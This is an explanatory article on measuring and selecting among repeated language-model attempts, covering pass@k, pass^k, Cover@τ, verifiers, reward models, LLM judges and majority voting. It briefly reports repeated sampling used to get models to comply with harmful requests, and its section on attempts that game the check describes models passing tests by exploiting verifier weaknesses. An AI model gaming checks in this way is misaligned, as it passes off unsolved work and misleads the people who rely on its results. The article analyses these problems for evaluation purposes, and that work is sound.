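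Some curves don't follow a power law. When researchers repeatedly tried to get several models to comply with harmful requests, the success rate for Llama 3 8B Instruct rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the rise in the average. In the opposite case, some problems have a success rate of exactly zero, and coverage levels off below 100% no matter how many attempts are made.

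### Forecasting pass@k beyond the available attempts

Forecasting pass@1,000 from 20 attempts per problem requires an assumption about the success rates. A common approach is to calculate pass@k for the values of k that the data allow, plot it on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this method forecast poorly and often predicted pass rates above 100%.

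One reason they give is that the points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. Ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal noise. Some datasets also don't follow a power law. Even when one does, the slope at small k may not hold at larger k. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.5/k + 0.05/k^0.2. Up to about k = 17, the first term is larger and the curve falls fairly steeply. By k = 1,000, the second term is about 25 times larger than the first, and the unsolved share falls much more slowly than the early points suggested.

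Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, then calculate pass@k from the fitted distribution. They also spend more attempts on hard problems. If k is 100, it makes no practical difference whether a problem's success rate is 25% or 75%, since the model will solve it either way. Their formula for the best allocation gives the most attempts to problems with a success rate of 1/(2k), which is 0.5% for k = 100. An evaluator doesn't know the success rates in advance, so their procedure picks the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by the fewest attempts.

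They tested this on logs with 10,000 attempts per problem, covering mathematics, programming and harmful requests, and used a small part of each log to predict the rest. Their predictions were the closest to the true values overall. However, they point out that if the real success rates don't follow a Beta distribution, the forecast can settle on a wrong answer even with unlimited data. The MATH figures above show how such an error can arise, although the Beta distribution there came from two summary numbers and theirs comes from the full counts.

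### Pass^k and repeated success

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with *τ-bench* because pass@k doesn't measure the consistency that customer service requires. A programmer with good tests can throw away nine failed programs and keep the tenth, but a shop's agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. They also gave the unbiased estimator, C(c, k)/C(n, k), for c successes in n trials. If an agent succeeds in six trials out of eight, for example, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%.

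The best agent in the original 2024 tests used GPT-4o and completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Yao and colleagues presented this as evidence of how inconsistent agents were. The score also shows that success depended heavily on the task. If every task had a success rate of 61%, pass^8 would be only 2%. By Jensen's inequality, differences in difficulty raise pass^k, whereas they lower pass@k. The agent must have nearly always succeeded on quite a few tasks.

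Pass^8 is the chance of completing the *same* task eight times. The chance of completing eight different tasks, each drawn at random from the benchmark, is pass@1 to the eighth power, or 2% in this case. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer, played by GPT-4, at temperature 1. Much of the variation between trials therefore came from customers wording the same request differently, so the score depends on how well the agent handles different wordings as well as on its own randomness.

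Agents have improved a lot since then. *GRADUS* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports results on *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average success rate of 90% and a pass^3 of 82%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning had an average of 89% and a pass^3 of 78%. The gap was wider on pass^3 because the second agent's failures were spread over more tasks.

Harder tasks have brought the scores down again. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) describes a set of banking tasks from the company that created *τ-bench*. The agent has to search 698 documents for the right products and procedures while it talks to the customer. At the launch in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks at the first try and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Pass^4 more than doubled while pass@1 rose by less than half, so the newer model's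 successes were more repeatable as well as more frequent. (The later tests gave every model a standard set of search tools, so the model may not deserve all the credit.)

On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* leaderboard, Qwen3.8 Max has since scored 51.3% on these banking tasks, Grok 4.6 has scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 has scored 50.5%. These are single-attempt scores, so the three models could still have very different pass^4 scores.

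### Cover@τ

Showing the whole distribution of success rates can avoid the choice between these scores. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which the model's success rate is at least τ. At τ = 0.8, for example, it is the share of problems that the model solves at least four times in five. For model A, Cover@τ is 100% up to τ = 0.5 and zero above that. For model B, it is 50% at every τ above zero.

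Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ. For a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k is the area under the curve k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) from τ = 0 to τ = p. Each problem therefore collects weight from all the thresholds up to its own success rate. Averaging over problems gives

pass@k = ∫ (from 0 to 1) of k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) · Cover@τ dτ

With k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight shifts towards low thresholds. Thresholds below 0.2 have 20% of the weight at k = 1 and 89% at k = 10. At k = 100, thresholds below 0.02 alone have 87%. Pass@100 therefore almost entirely measures how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally, and a problem it solves 10% of the time counts almost as much as one it solves every time.

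The same reasoning works for pass^k, with weights of k · τ^(k − 1), which are larger at high thresholds. At k = 10, thresholds above 0.8 have 89% of the weight, so pass^10 mostly reflects the problems that the model solves nearly every time.

Cover@τ can easily misclassify problems near the threshold because it estimates success rates from a limited number of attempts. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 70%, it has a 38% chance of succeeding at least eight times out of ten, which would lead the evaluator to wrongly count the problem at τ = 0.8. Unlike pass@k and pass^k, Cover@τ has no simple correction for this, so it needs many attempts per problem.

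### How two models swap places

If model B always solves 60% of the problems instead of 50%, it beats model A at k = 1, by 60% to 50%. Model A leads on pass@2, by 75% to 60%, and stays ahead on pass@k for every larger k, while the modified B leads on pass^k for every k. Which model is better therefore depends on the score used.

Such swaps are possible only if the Cover@τ curves cross. Dragoi and colleagues prove that if one model's curve is at least as high as another's at every τ, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. The same holds for pass^k, because its weights are never negative either. But curves can cross without any swap in pass@k. The original models A and B tie at k = 1 and A leads at every larger k, even though B has more problems above every threshold over 0.5. A reader who saw only pass@k would not learn that B was more dependable on half of the benchmark.

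In current results, some models swap places in the ranking as k grows. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, at 66.5%, compared with 57.4% for Kimi-K3. But Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, so it would be the best choice with 20 attempts and an oracle to pick out a correct one.

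Two models in the same results look a lot like models A and B. GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 was 58.3%, less than a percentage point above Kimi-K3's, but its pass^20 was 46.9%, against 17.6% for Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra mostly either completes a task reliably or fails it, while Kimi-K3 succeeds some of the time on a much wider range of tasks.

These pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts counts as 0.36 of a task in the plug-in score, but as zero in the unbiased one. This can't reverse the order of these two models, because given GPT-6 Astra's average success rate, the plug-in estimate could add at most 22 points to its score, and the two models are 29 points apart.

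The ranking of training methods can also change with τ. Dragoi and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them on calculus problems of a kind absent from the training. One algorithm, GRPO, gave a pass@1 of 59.7%, and another, KL-Cov, gave 58.6%. At τ = 0.2, GRPO led by 66% to 62%, but at τ = 0.8, KL-Cov led by 56.3% to 48.7%. Someone choosing by pass@1 would therefore pick GRPO, even though the model trained with KL-Cov solves more problems dependably.

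Training a model can change the distribution in a similar way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that reinforcement learning sometimes raises pass@k at small k and lowers it at large k because it pushes success rates towards one on some problems and towards zero on others.

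## Best-of-n selection and the verifier it depends on

For the accuracy of best-of-n to equal pass@n, four conditions have to hold:

- The verifier is available at the time of use, without the answer key.
- It accepts no wrong answers.
- It accepts right answers.
- The user can afford both the attempts and the checking.

A verifier's most harmful error is accepting wrong answers, because extra attempts can't make up for it. If a verifier only rejects some right answers, the system can usually keep trying until the verifier accepts one.

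### Proof checkers

A proof checker is the closest thing to an oracle that people use. It is a program that checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It needs no answer key, and unless it has a bug, it accepts no wrong proofs.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", and the proof passed a check in the programming language Lean. The agents took about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify the Lean proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. People still have to confirm that the formal statement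 matches the problem they care about.

Few users could afford the attempts. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI used a different, internal model.

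One verified success is also weak evidence about the typical attempt. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while they worked on Navier–Stokes, so they weren't making 10,000 independent attempts, and nobody can calculate a success rate from them. If the whole effort counts as one attempt, it succeeded, but a system with a 5% success rate would sometimes succeed on its first attempt too. OpenAI had set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, so it had several chances at a famous result.

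A finished proof also doesn't show the failed attempts that came before it. Anthropic's model Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, and Anthropic reports that a number of initial attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps a project's theorems and how they depend on one another. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform, the proof took 11 days and needed 29,500 intermediate theorems.

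Repeated attempts can achieve far more when an agent checks each intermediate theorem separately. Suppose a proof needs 100 theorems and an agent has a 50% chance of proving each one per attempt. An agent that writes the whole proof before checking any of it succeeds about once in 10^30 attempts. If it checks each theorem as it goes and retries the failures, it needs about 200 attempts at individual theorems. Partial work also stays usable. In the Fermat project, failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

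### Software tests

Software tests are the most common verifier for code, but they are less reliable than proof checkers. The best-known experiment with them uses SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues, mostly bug reports. A model edits the project's code, and unit tests hidden from the model check whether the edit resolves the issue.

In 2024, Brown and colleagues gave the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 independent attempts at each issue. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, limited to one attempt, solved 43%.

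The 56% is coverage, because the same hidden tests served as both verifier and grader. A developer with a new bug report has the project's existing tests, but usually none that check for the fix. To reach 56%, the developer would have to write such tests or pick out a good patch from up to 250 by some other means.

The same problem affects the paper's price comparison. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The DeepSeek model therefore saved 9 to 13 cents per issue, which is less than it would cost to have a developer read five patches and choose one.

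Brown and colleagues also found that the tests for 11.3% of the issues could give different results when run again on the same code, and occasionally failed even the benchmark's own reference solution. Two issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, and some of the model's patches didn't impose one, so they passed only when the order happened to be right. Repeated sampling makes a lucky pass more likely. If a test wrongly passes a bad patch 1% of the time, at least one of 250 bad patches will pass with probability 92%. The results were similar when Brown and colleagues excluded the affected issues.

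Other tests reject correct code. CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, comes with a list of correct solutions. When Brown and colleagues ran the tests on these solutions, some failed on 35 of the 122 problems that had Python solutions. Some tests use inputs that the problem description rules out. In other cases, the problem allows several right outputs, but its tests accept only one. A model that passes such a problem after many attempts may have been writing correct code all along, until one attempt happened to produce the accepted output.

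### Choosing a patch without the hidden tests

Newer systems can recover much of the coverage on software tasks without seeing the hidden tests. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran the small model GPT-5.4 nano eight times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark. Language models acting as critics rejected some of the resulting patches. Other model calls compared the rest in pairs, and the system submitted the patch that won the most comparisons.

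| Benchmark | One attempt | Coverage | Selected answer | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 2.6 points |
| MATH, two hardest levels | 48.8% | 75.0% | 71.2% | 3.8 points |
| miniF2F-hard (formal proofs) | 19.5% | 32.3% | 25.0% | 7.3 points |

On SWE-bench Verified, the system achieved 78% of the improvement that an oracle would have. Of the tasks it still failed, 89% had no correct patch among the eight candidates, so better selection would hardly have helped. Nor would more attempts have helped much, since 16 raised coverage only to 79.2%. The gain on miniF2F-hard could be due to chance (p = 0.064), and a user with formal proofs could run the proof checker and get the full 32.3%.

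High coverage doesn't guarantee a result like this. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' patches from Qwen3.6-27B had 79.2% coverage, almost the same as for GPT-5.4 nano, but the system chose correctly on only 67.0% of tasks. This rose to 69.6% when the comparing model could look at the rest of the project's code. The patches were the same in both cases, so the whole improvement came from giving the selector better information.

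The cost of repeated sampling and selection can also cancel a small model's price advantage. The GPT-5.4 nano system scored 75.5% at $0.97 per task with one vote for each pair of patches, and 76.2% at $1.10 with three. The much larger Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly scored 76.4% at $1.05 per task. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but it suggests that running a small model eight times and choosing among the patches costs about as much as using the larger model.

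### What a faulty verifier does to accuracy

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the accuracy of best-of-n with an imperfect verifier. Let τ be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. For a problem with success rate p, a single attempt is right and accepted with probability a = τp. The verifier accepts an attempt, right or wrong, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p).

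Suppose the system checks its attempts one at a time and submits the first that the verifier accepts. To succeed on attempt i, the verifier has to reject the i − 1 attempts before it and then accept a right answer, which has probability (1 − s)^(i − 1) · a. Adding these probabilities for N attempts gives

success = a · [1 + (1 − s) + ... + (1 − s)^(N − 1)] = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and a/s is the probability that an accepted answer is right. If the verifier rejects every attempt, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

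The formula also holds when the system makes all N attempts and picks at random among the accepted ones. Iyengar proves this by putting the attempts in a random order, so the first accepted attempt is equally likely to be any of the accepted ones. A system can therefore stop at the first accepted answer without losing accuracy. In simulations based on CodeContests, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget.

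As N grows, the probability that the verifier accepts at least one answer approaches 1, and accuracy approaches a/s. The table gives results for a verifier that accepts every right answer (τ = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05).

| Attempts | Coverage, p = 0.1 | Delivered accuracy, p = 0.1 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Delivered accuracy, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 10% | 8% |
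| 100 | 100% | 69% | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 69% | 100% | 17% |

The ceiling is much lower for the harder problem because wrong answers outnumber right ones 99 to 1. Passing the check multiplies an answer's odds of being right by τ/f, which is 20 here. With p = 0.1, the odds go from 1:9 to 20:9, or 69%. With p = 0.01, they go from 1:99 to 20:99, or 17%. To reach a ceiling of 95% on the harder problem, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 1,900. Repeated sampling is most useful on problems that a model rarely solves, which are also the ones that need the best verifier.

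With few attempts, the same verifier looks almost perfect. Iyengar proves that false positives can lower accuracy by at most N times f. For p = 0.1 and two attempts, coverage is 19.0% and accuracy is 18.5%, a loss of under half a point. A pilot with two or three attempts per problem could easily miss a flaw that stops accuracy from improving at 50 attempts.

Rejecting right answers usually means the system needs more attempts, but it doesn't lower the ceiling. If a verifier accepts no wrong answers but only half of the right ones, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p/2)^N. The success rate still approaches 100% as N grows, but the system needs about twice as many attempts to reach a given success rate. If the verifier rejects every right answer to a particular problem, more attempts never help on that problem.

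If a model has only one attempt and the verifier wrongly rejects it, there is no other attempt to submit. Iyengar examined records of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, where a language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting every patch solved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting only patches with an estimate of at least 0.5 solved 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method, which sets the strictness of the verifier, used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

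### Weak tests and weak models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured the ceiling a/s on real programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used the original tests from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and the much larger sets of tests for the same problems in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the grader. Each model made at least 200 attempts at every HumanEval problem and 50 at every MBPP problem.

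Some programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set. One was meant to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt. The difference came largely from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems studied, for instance, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were right. Stroebl and colleagues note that none of this would have been visible if the original tests had served as both verifier and grader, as they do in pass@k.

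### When wrong answers cost something

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave a system 1 point for submitting a right program, subtracted a fixed penalty for submitting a wrong one, and gave 0 points if no program passed the tests within K attempts. They deducted nothing for the attempts. With a penalty of 4 points, the best K was 5 or less for all four models in their main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

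Across a benchmark, extra attempts can be harmful even when their compute is ignored, because the problems that still have no accepted program after a few attempts are mostly hard ones, on which most accepted programs are wrong. On any single problem, though, an accepted program is as likely to be right on the fiftieth attempt as on the first, so if one more attempt is worth making, the next one is too.

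Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+ illustrates this. It treats 58% of problems as easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and 42% as hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. If the penalty for a wrong program is 1 point, the expected points per problem from each attempt are:

| Attempt | From easy problems | From hard problems | Total |
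|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.486 | −0.037 | +0.449 |
| 2 | +0.047 | −0.024 | +0.023 |
| 3 | +0.005 | −0.016 | −0.011 |

The best policy is to make two attempts and then give up. If the penalty is 2 points, it is best to stop after one attempt, and if it is above about 5 points, not to use the model at all. With no penalty, it is always better to continue, though accuracy can't rise above 72%.

The best number of attempts varied a lot between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose only slowly with more attempts, so the best number was much higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They used only human-written tests on short programs, whereas users would often have to rely on model-written tests, which may be worse.

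### Stronger models and false positives

Iyengar repeated the analysis in 2026 and found what looks like the opposite result. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, the false positive rate rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between strength and false positive rate was 0.97 on HumanEval+ and 0.95 for ten models on MBPP+.

The two results are compatible because they use different denominators. Iyengar's figure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. Stroebl and colleagues reported the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many right programs the model writes. Suppose a weak model has a success rate of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1.5%, while a strong one has a success rate of 0.87 and a false positive rate of 31%. Then 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared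 with 4% of the strong model's. The strong model writes few wrong programs, but they are much more likely to pass the tests, probably because many of them fail only in unusual cases.

A false positive rate measured with one model can therefore be badly wrong for the next. For verifiers that give a score, adjusting the threshold may fix this. Iyengar used 19 reward models, models trained to score answers, to compare answers from two sizes of Llama 3.1 on MATH-500 (a set of 500 competition maths problems). At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller one's. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, as expected by chance. A fixed set of tests has no threshold to adjust, so the only remedy is to write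 better tests.

### Reward models

A system with a reward model usually submits the highest-scoring answer. In theory, it can use the scores to distinguish between answers that would all pass a simple check.

Early results were disappointing. Brown and colleagues selected from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems using a reward model, majority voting, and a vote weighted by reward. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000, the largest improvement in the share of problems solved by any method was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra attempts produced correct answers to another 15% of the problems, but the methods selected almost none of those answers.

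A better verifier might have found more of the right answers. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 right answers to GSM8K, an easier set of maths word problems, and judged it sound in over 90% of cases, even on problems that the model rarely solved. Most of these answers were not lucky guesses, so a verifier would have had good reasoning to detect.

With many attempts, the average quality of the scores matters less than whether the highest-scoring answers are right. Iyengar proves that as N grows, accuracy approaches the share of right answers among those with the highest scores. If a few wrong answers get the highest scores, accuracy can fall as attempts increase, whereas with an accept-or-reject verifier on a single problem it can only level off.

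Suppose half of all attempts are right and the reward model scores them 8. It scores most wrong answers 5, but 1% of them contain something it overrates, and these score 10. With one attempt, accuracy is 50%. With ten, it is 95%, because there is nearly always a right answer and rarely an overrated one. Accuracy falls to 61% with 100 attempts and to under 1% with 1,000, because the attempts then almost certainly include an overrated answer, which is selected. Stroebl and colleagues cite 2022 work by Gao and colleagues on the same danger, that optimising against an imperfect reward model makes true performance worse.

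Combining several verifiers can help on some benchmarks but not others. Iyengar tested Weaver, which merges many verifiers' scores into one. On MATH-500, the answers with the top Weaver scores were right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers accepted by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver reached about 43%, while a single call to a judge reached 46% to 49%.

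Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, describes a different kind of trained verifier, a model that learns to reconstruct the reasoning that leads from a question to a given answer. It scores an attempt by calculating how likely the attempt's reasoning is, given the question and the attempt's own answer, so it doesn't need the answer key. Korman compares it to the verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues trained for maths word problems in 2021.

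On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target, this verifier raised selection accuracy to 96.9%, from 75.3% for majority voting. The model that wrote the answers had a pass@32 of 91%, so the 96.9% presumably covers only the problems with at least one right answer to select. Countdown is a convenient test, but a user wouldn't need a trained verifier for it, since they could check answers with simple arithmetic.

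### Judges that make the same mistakes

When no test or proof checker exists, many systems use a language model to judge each answer. Iyengar measured eight such judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so its approval less than doubled the odds that an answer was right.

Asking more judges would help if their mistakes were independent. If each of nine judges accepted a random 30% of wrong answers, a majority vote would accept only about 10% of them. But if all nine accepted the same 30%, the majority vote would still accept 30%.

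The judges in Iyengar's data were closer to the second situation on MATH-500. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority vote of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. More votes raise the ceiling on a problem only if they improve the ratio of right answers accepted to wrong answers accepted, and that ratio got worse on 61% of the problems. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the extra calls weren't worth their cost.

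The same procedure worked on GPQA. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four attempts and 4.8 points with 64. Iyengar had first forecast a gain of 10 points for 64 attempts. That forecast was too high because Iyengar assumed that the judges were equally accurate on every question, when their accuracy varied with the question's difficulty. Measuring their accuracy separately for each question in a pilot lowered the forecast to 4.6 points. The formula is likely to be off by a similar margin when an evaluator knows only a judge's average error rates.

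Comparing answers in pairs can work better than judging them one at a time. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that on GSM-Plus, a set of maths word problems, critics that scored each answer separately often gave several the same top score. The share of ties rose from 56% with two attempts to 93% with eight, which left little basis for choosing an answer. Pairwise comparisons still captured 77% to 80% of the available gain.

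Their theory also suggests that repeated votes can make even a poor judge reliable. If a judge prefers the right answer with probability 0.5 + σ, and its votes are independent, then a majority of r votes is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). In the Qwen experiment, access to the project's code raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09. At 0.09, the bound guarantees an error rate below 5% after about 185 votes per pair. In practice, votes beyond the third added little for GPT-5.4 nano, which suggests that repeated votes by the same model were far from independent. If a judge tends to prefer wrong answers, more votes make it worse, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues found a case where selection gave worse results than no selection.

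### Attempts that game the check

An attempt can also pass a check by exploiting a weakness in it, without doing the task. A program might produce the outputs the tests check for without solving the general problem, or interfere with how the tests measure success. Even if a model rarely exploits such weaknesses, best-of-n tends to select the attempts in which it does.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and games the check once in 100, and the verifier rejects everything else. The verifier then accepts ten gamed answers for every right one, so after enough attempts, 91% of submissions are gamed. On an easy problem that the model solves half the time, the same rate of gaming affects only 2% of submissions. A developer who checks a random sample of attempts could therefore conclude that gaming is rare, even though it produces most of the answers submitted to hard problems.

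Training can strengthen the tendency. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses.

Evaluators try to prevent gaming by demanding evidence that is hard to fake. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several such checks. In one security test, the model has to retrieve a secret generated during the test, and a judge model then confirms that it solved the intended problem without taking a shortcut. Another treats a program crash as just a lead and gives full credit only for reproducible results with proof that the verifier controls. A test of writing fast code for OpenAI's hardware doesn't count solutions that do the work elsewhere or manipulate the benchmark.

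A second check lowers the false positive rate, but on very hard problems it has to be extremely accurate. In the example above, a check that caught 90% of the gamed attempts and kept every right answer would still leave half of the submissions gamed.

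## Majority voting and the most common answer

Majority voting needs no verifier, only a way to tell when two answers are the same.

### Self-consistency step by step

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for problems that a model solves by reasoning in words. It has four steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples that end with "The answer is" and the answer, so that it writes out its own reasoning in the same form.
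2. Sample many responses to the new problem. The main experiments used 40, at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning. For arithmetic, this is the first number after "The answer is".
4. Count the answers and return the most common one.

On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 responses and 56.5% with a single response. The single response was generated at temperature 0, which always picks the most likely token, so 56.5% is not the pass@1 of the responses used in the vote. Weaker models gained less. UL2-20B rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K and stayed at 0% on a task of joining the last letters of words.

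Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the response, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%). The model gave right and wrong responses similar probabilities, so the weights were nearly equal.

The method relies on the hypothesis by Wang, Wei and colleagues that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more than incorrect ones do. This is true of some problems and false of others, and with enough votes, whether the method answers a problem correctly depends only on whether the hypothesis is true of that problem.

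### What the vote converges to

Take one problem, and let q(a) be the probability that a single attempt gives the answer a. Suppose one answer, m, is more probable than any other. Pick a rival answer b and score each attempt +1 if it gives m, −1 if it gives b and 0 otherwise. The expected score is d = q(m) − q(b), which is positive. By the law of large numbers, the average score over k independent attempts approaches d as k grows, so m ends up ahead of b. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives the speed:

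probability that b ties with or beats m ≤ e^(−k·d²/2)

The probability that m fails to win is at most the sum of these terms over all rivals. With a finite number of possible answers, the sum goes to zero as k grows, so the vote almost certainly returns m for large k.

Accuracy on the problem therefore tends to 100% if the model's most common answer is correct and to 0% if it isn't. Averaged over a benchmark, it tends to the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick, who prove the same result, call this share the modal ceiling. It depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature, but not on the number of votes.

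The correct answer wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if it gets far less than half of them. But when a wrong answer is almost as likely, the vote needs many attempts to be reliable. If the correct answer has a probability of 30%, one wrong answer has 28% and the rest are rare, the vote needs about 4,000 attempts to be right 95% of the time.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that the accuracy of self-consistency "improves monotonically with N", the number of attempts. This can be true only when the correct answer is the model's most common answer.

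### Two problems with the same pass@10

Suppose a model answers each of two problems correctly 30% of the time. On the first, it gives seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. On the second, it gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and five others 5% of the time each. In the table, ties are broken at random.

| Attempts | Pass@k on either problem | Vote accuracy, scattered errors | Vote accuracy, one common error |
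|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 57% | 28% |
| 100 | 100% | over 99% | 4% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Both problems have the same success rate, so they also have the same pass@1, pass@k and pass^k. They differ only in their wrong answers. With ten attempts, voting lowers the score on the second problem by just 2 points, so a small pilot would reveal little about what happens with 100 attempts.

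### The measured gap

Across the MATH benchmark, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's selection gap grew from 42 points at 100 attempts per problem to 57 at 10,000, even with the selection method that improved most. With voting, the gap grew because the model gets most of the newly solved problems right less than once in a hundred attempts, which is too rarely for the correct answer to become the most common.

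Bay and Yearick measured the limit of voting with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which made 256 attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% by about 64 attempts and then barely changed, while coverage rose to 88%. The model's success rate was above one half on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's correct answers came from problems the model usually gets wrong. On those problems, its errors were scattered enough that the correct answer was still the most common.

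Majority voting also misses some correct answers from newer reasoning models. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open models 150 questions from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. With 16 attempts per question, the vote was right 78.4% of the time and at least one attempt was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the attempts in 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the 16 answers could have given the right one.

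| Problems and model | Attempts | Majority vote | Coverage | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10,000 | 97% | 100% | 3 points |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 87% | 100% | 13 points |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 45% | 88% | 43 points |
| Recent contests, three reasoning models | 16 | 78.4% | 87.7% | 9.3 points |

The last gap would probably be larger with more attempts, since coverage keeps rising after the majority answer stops changing. Gaps measured at different k aren't directly comparable.

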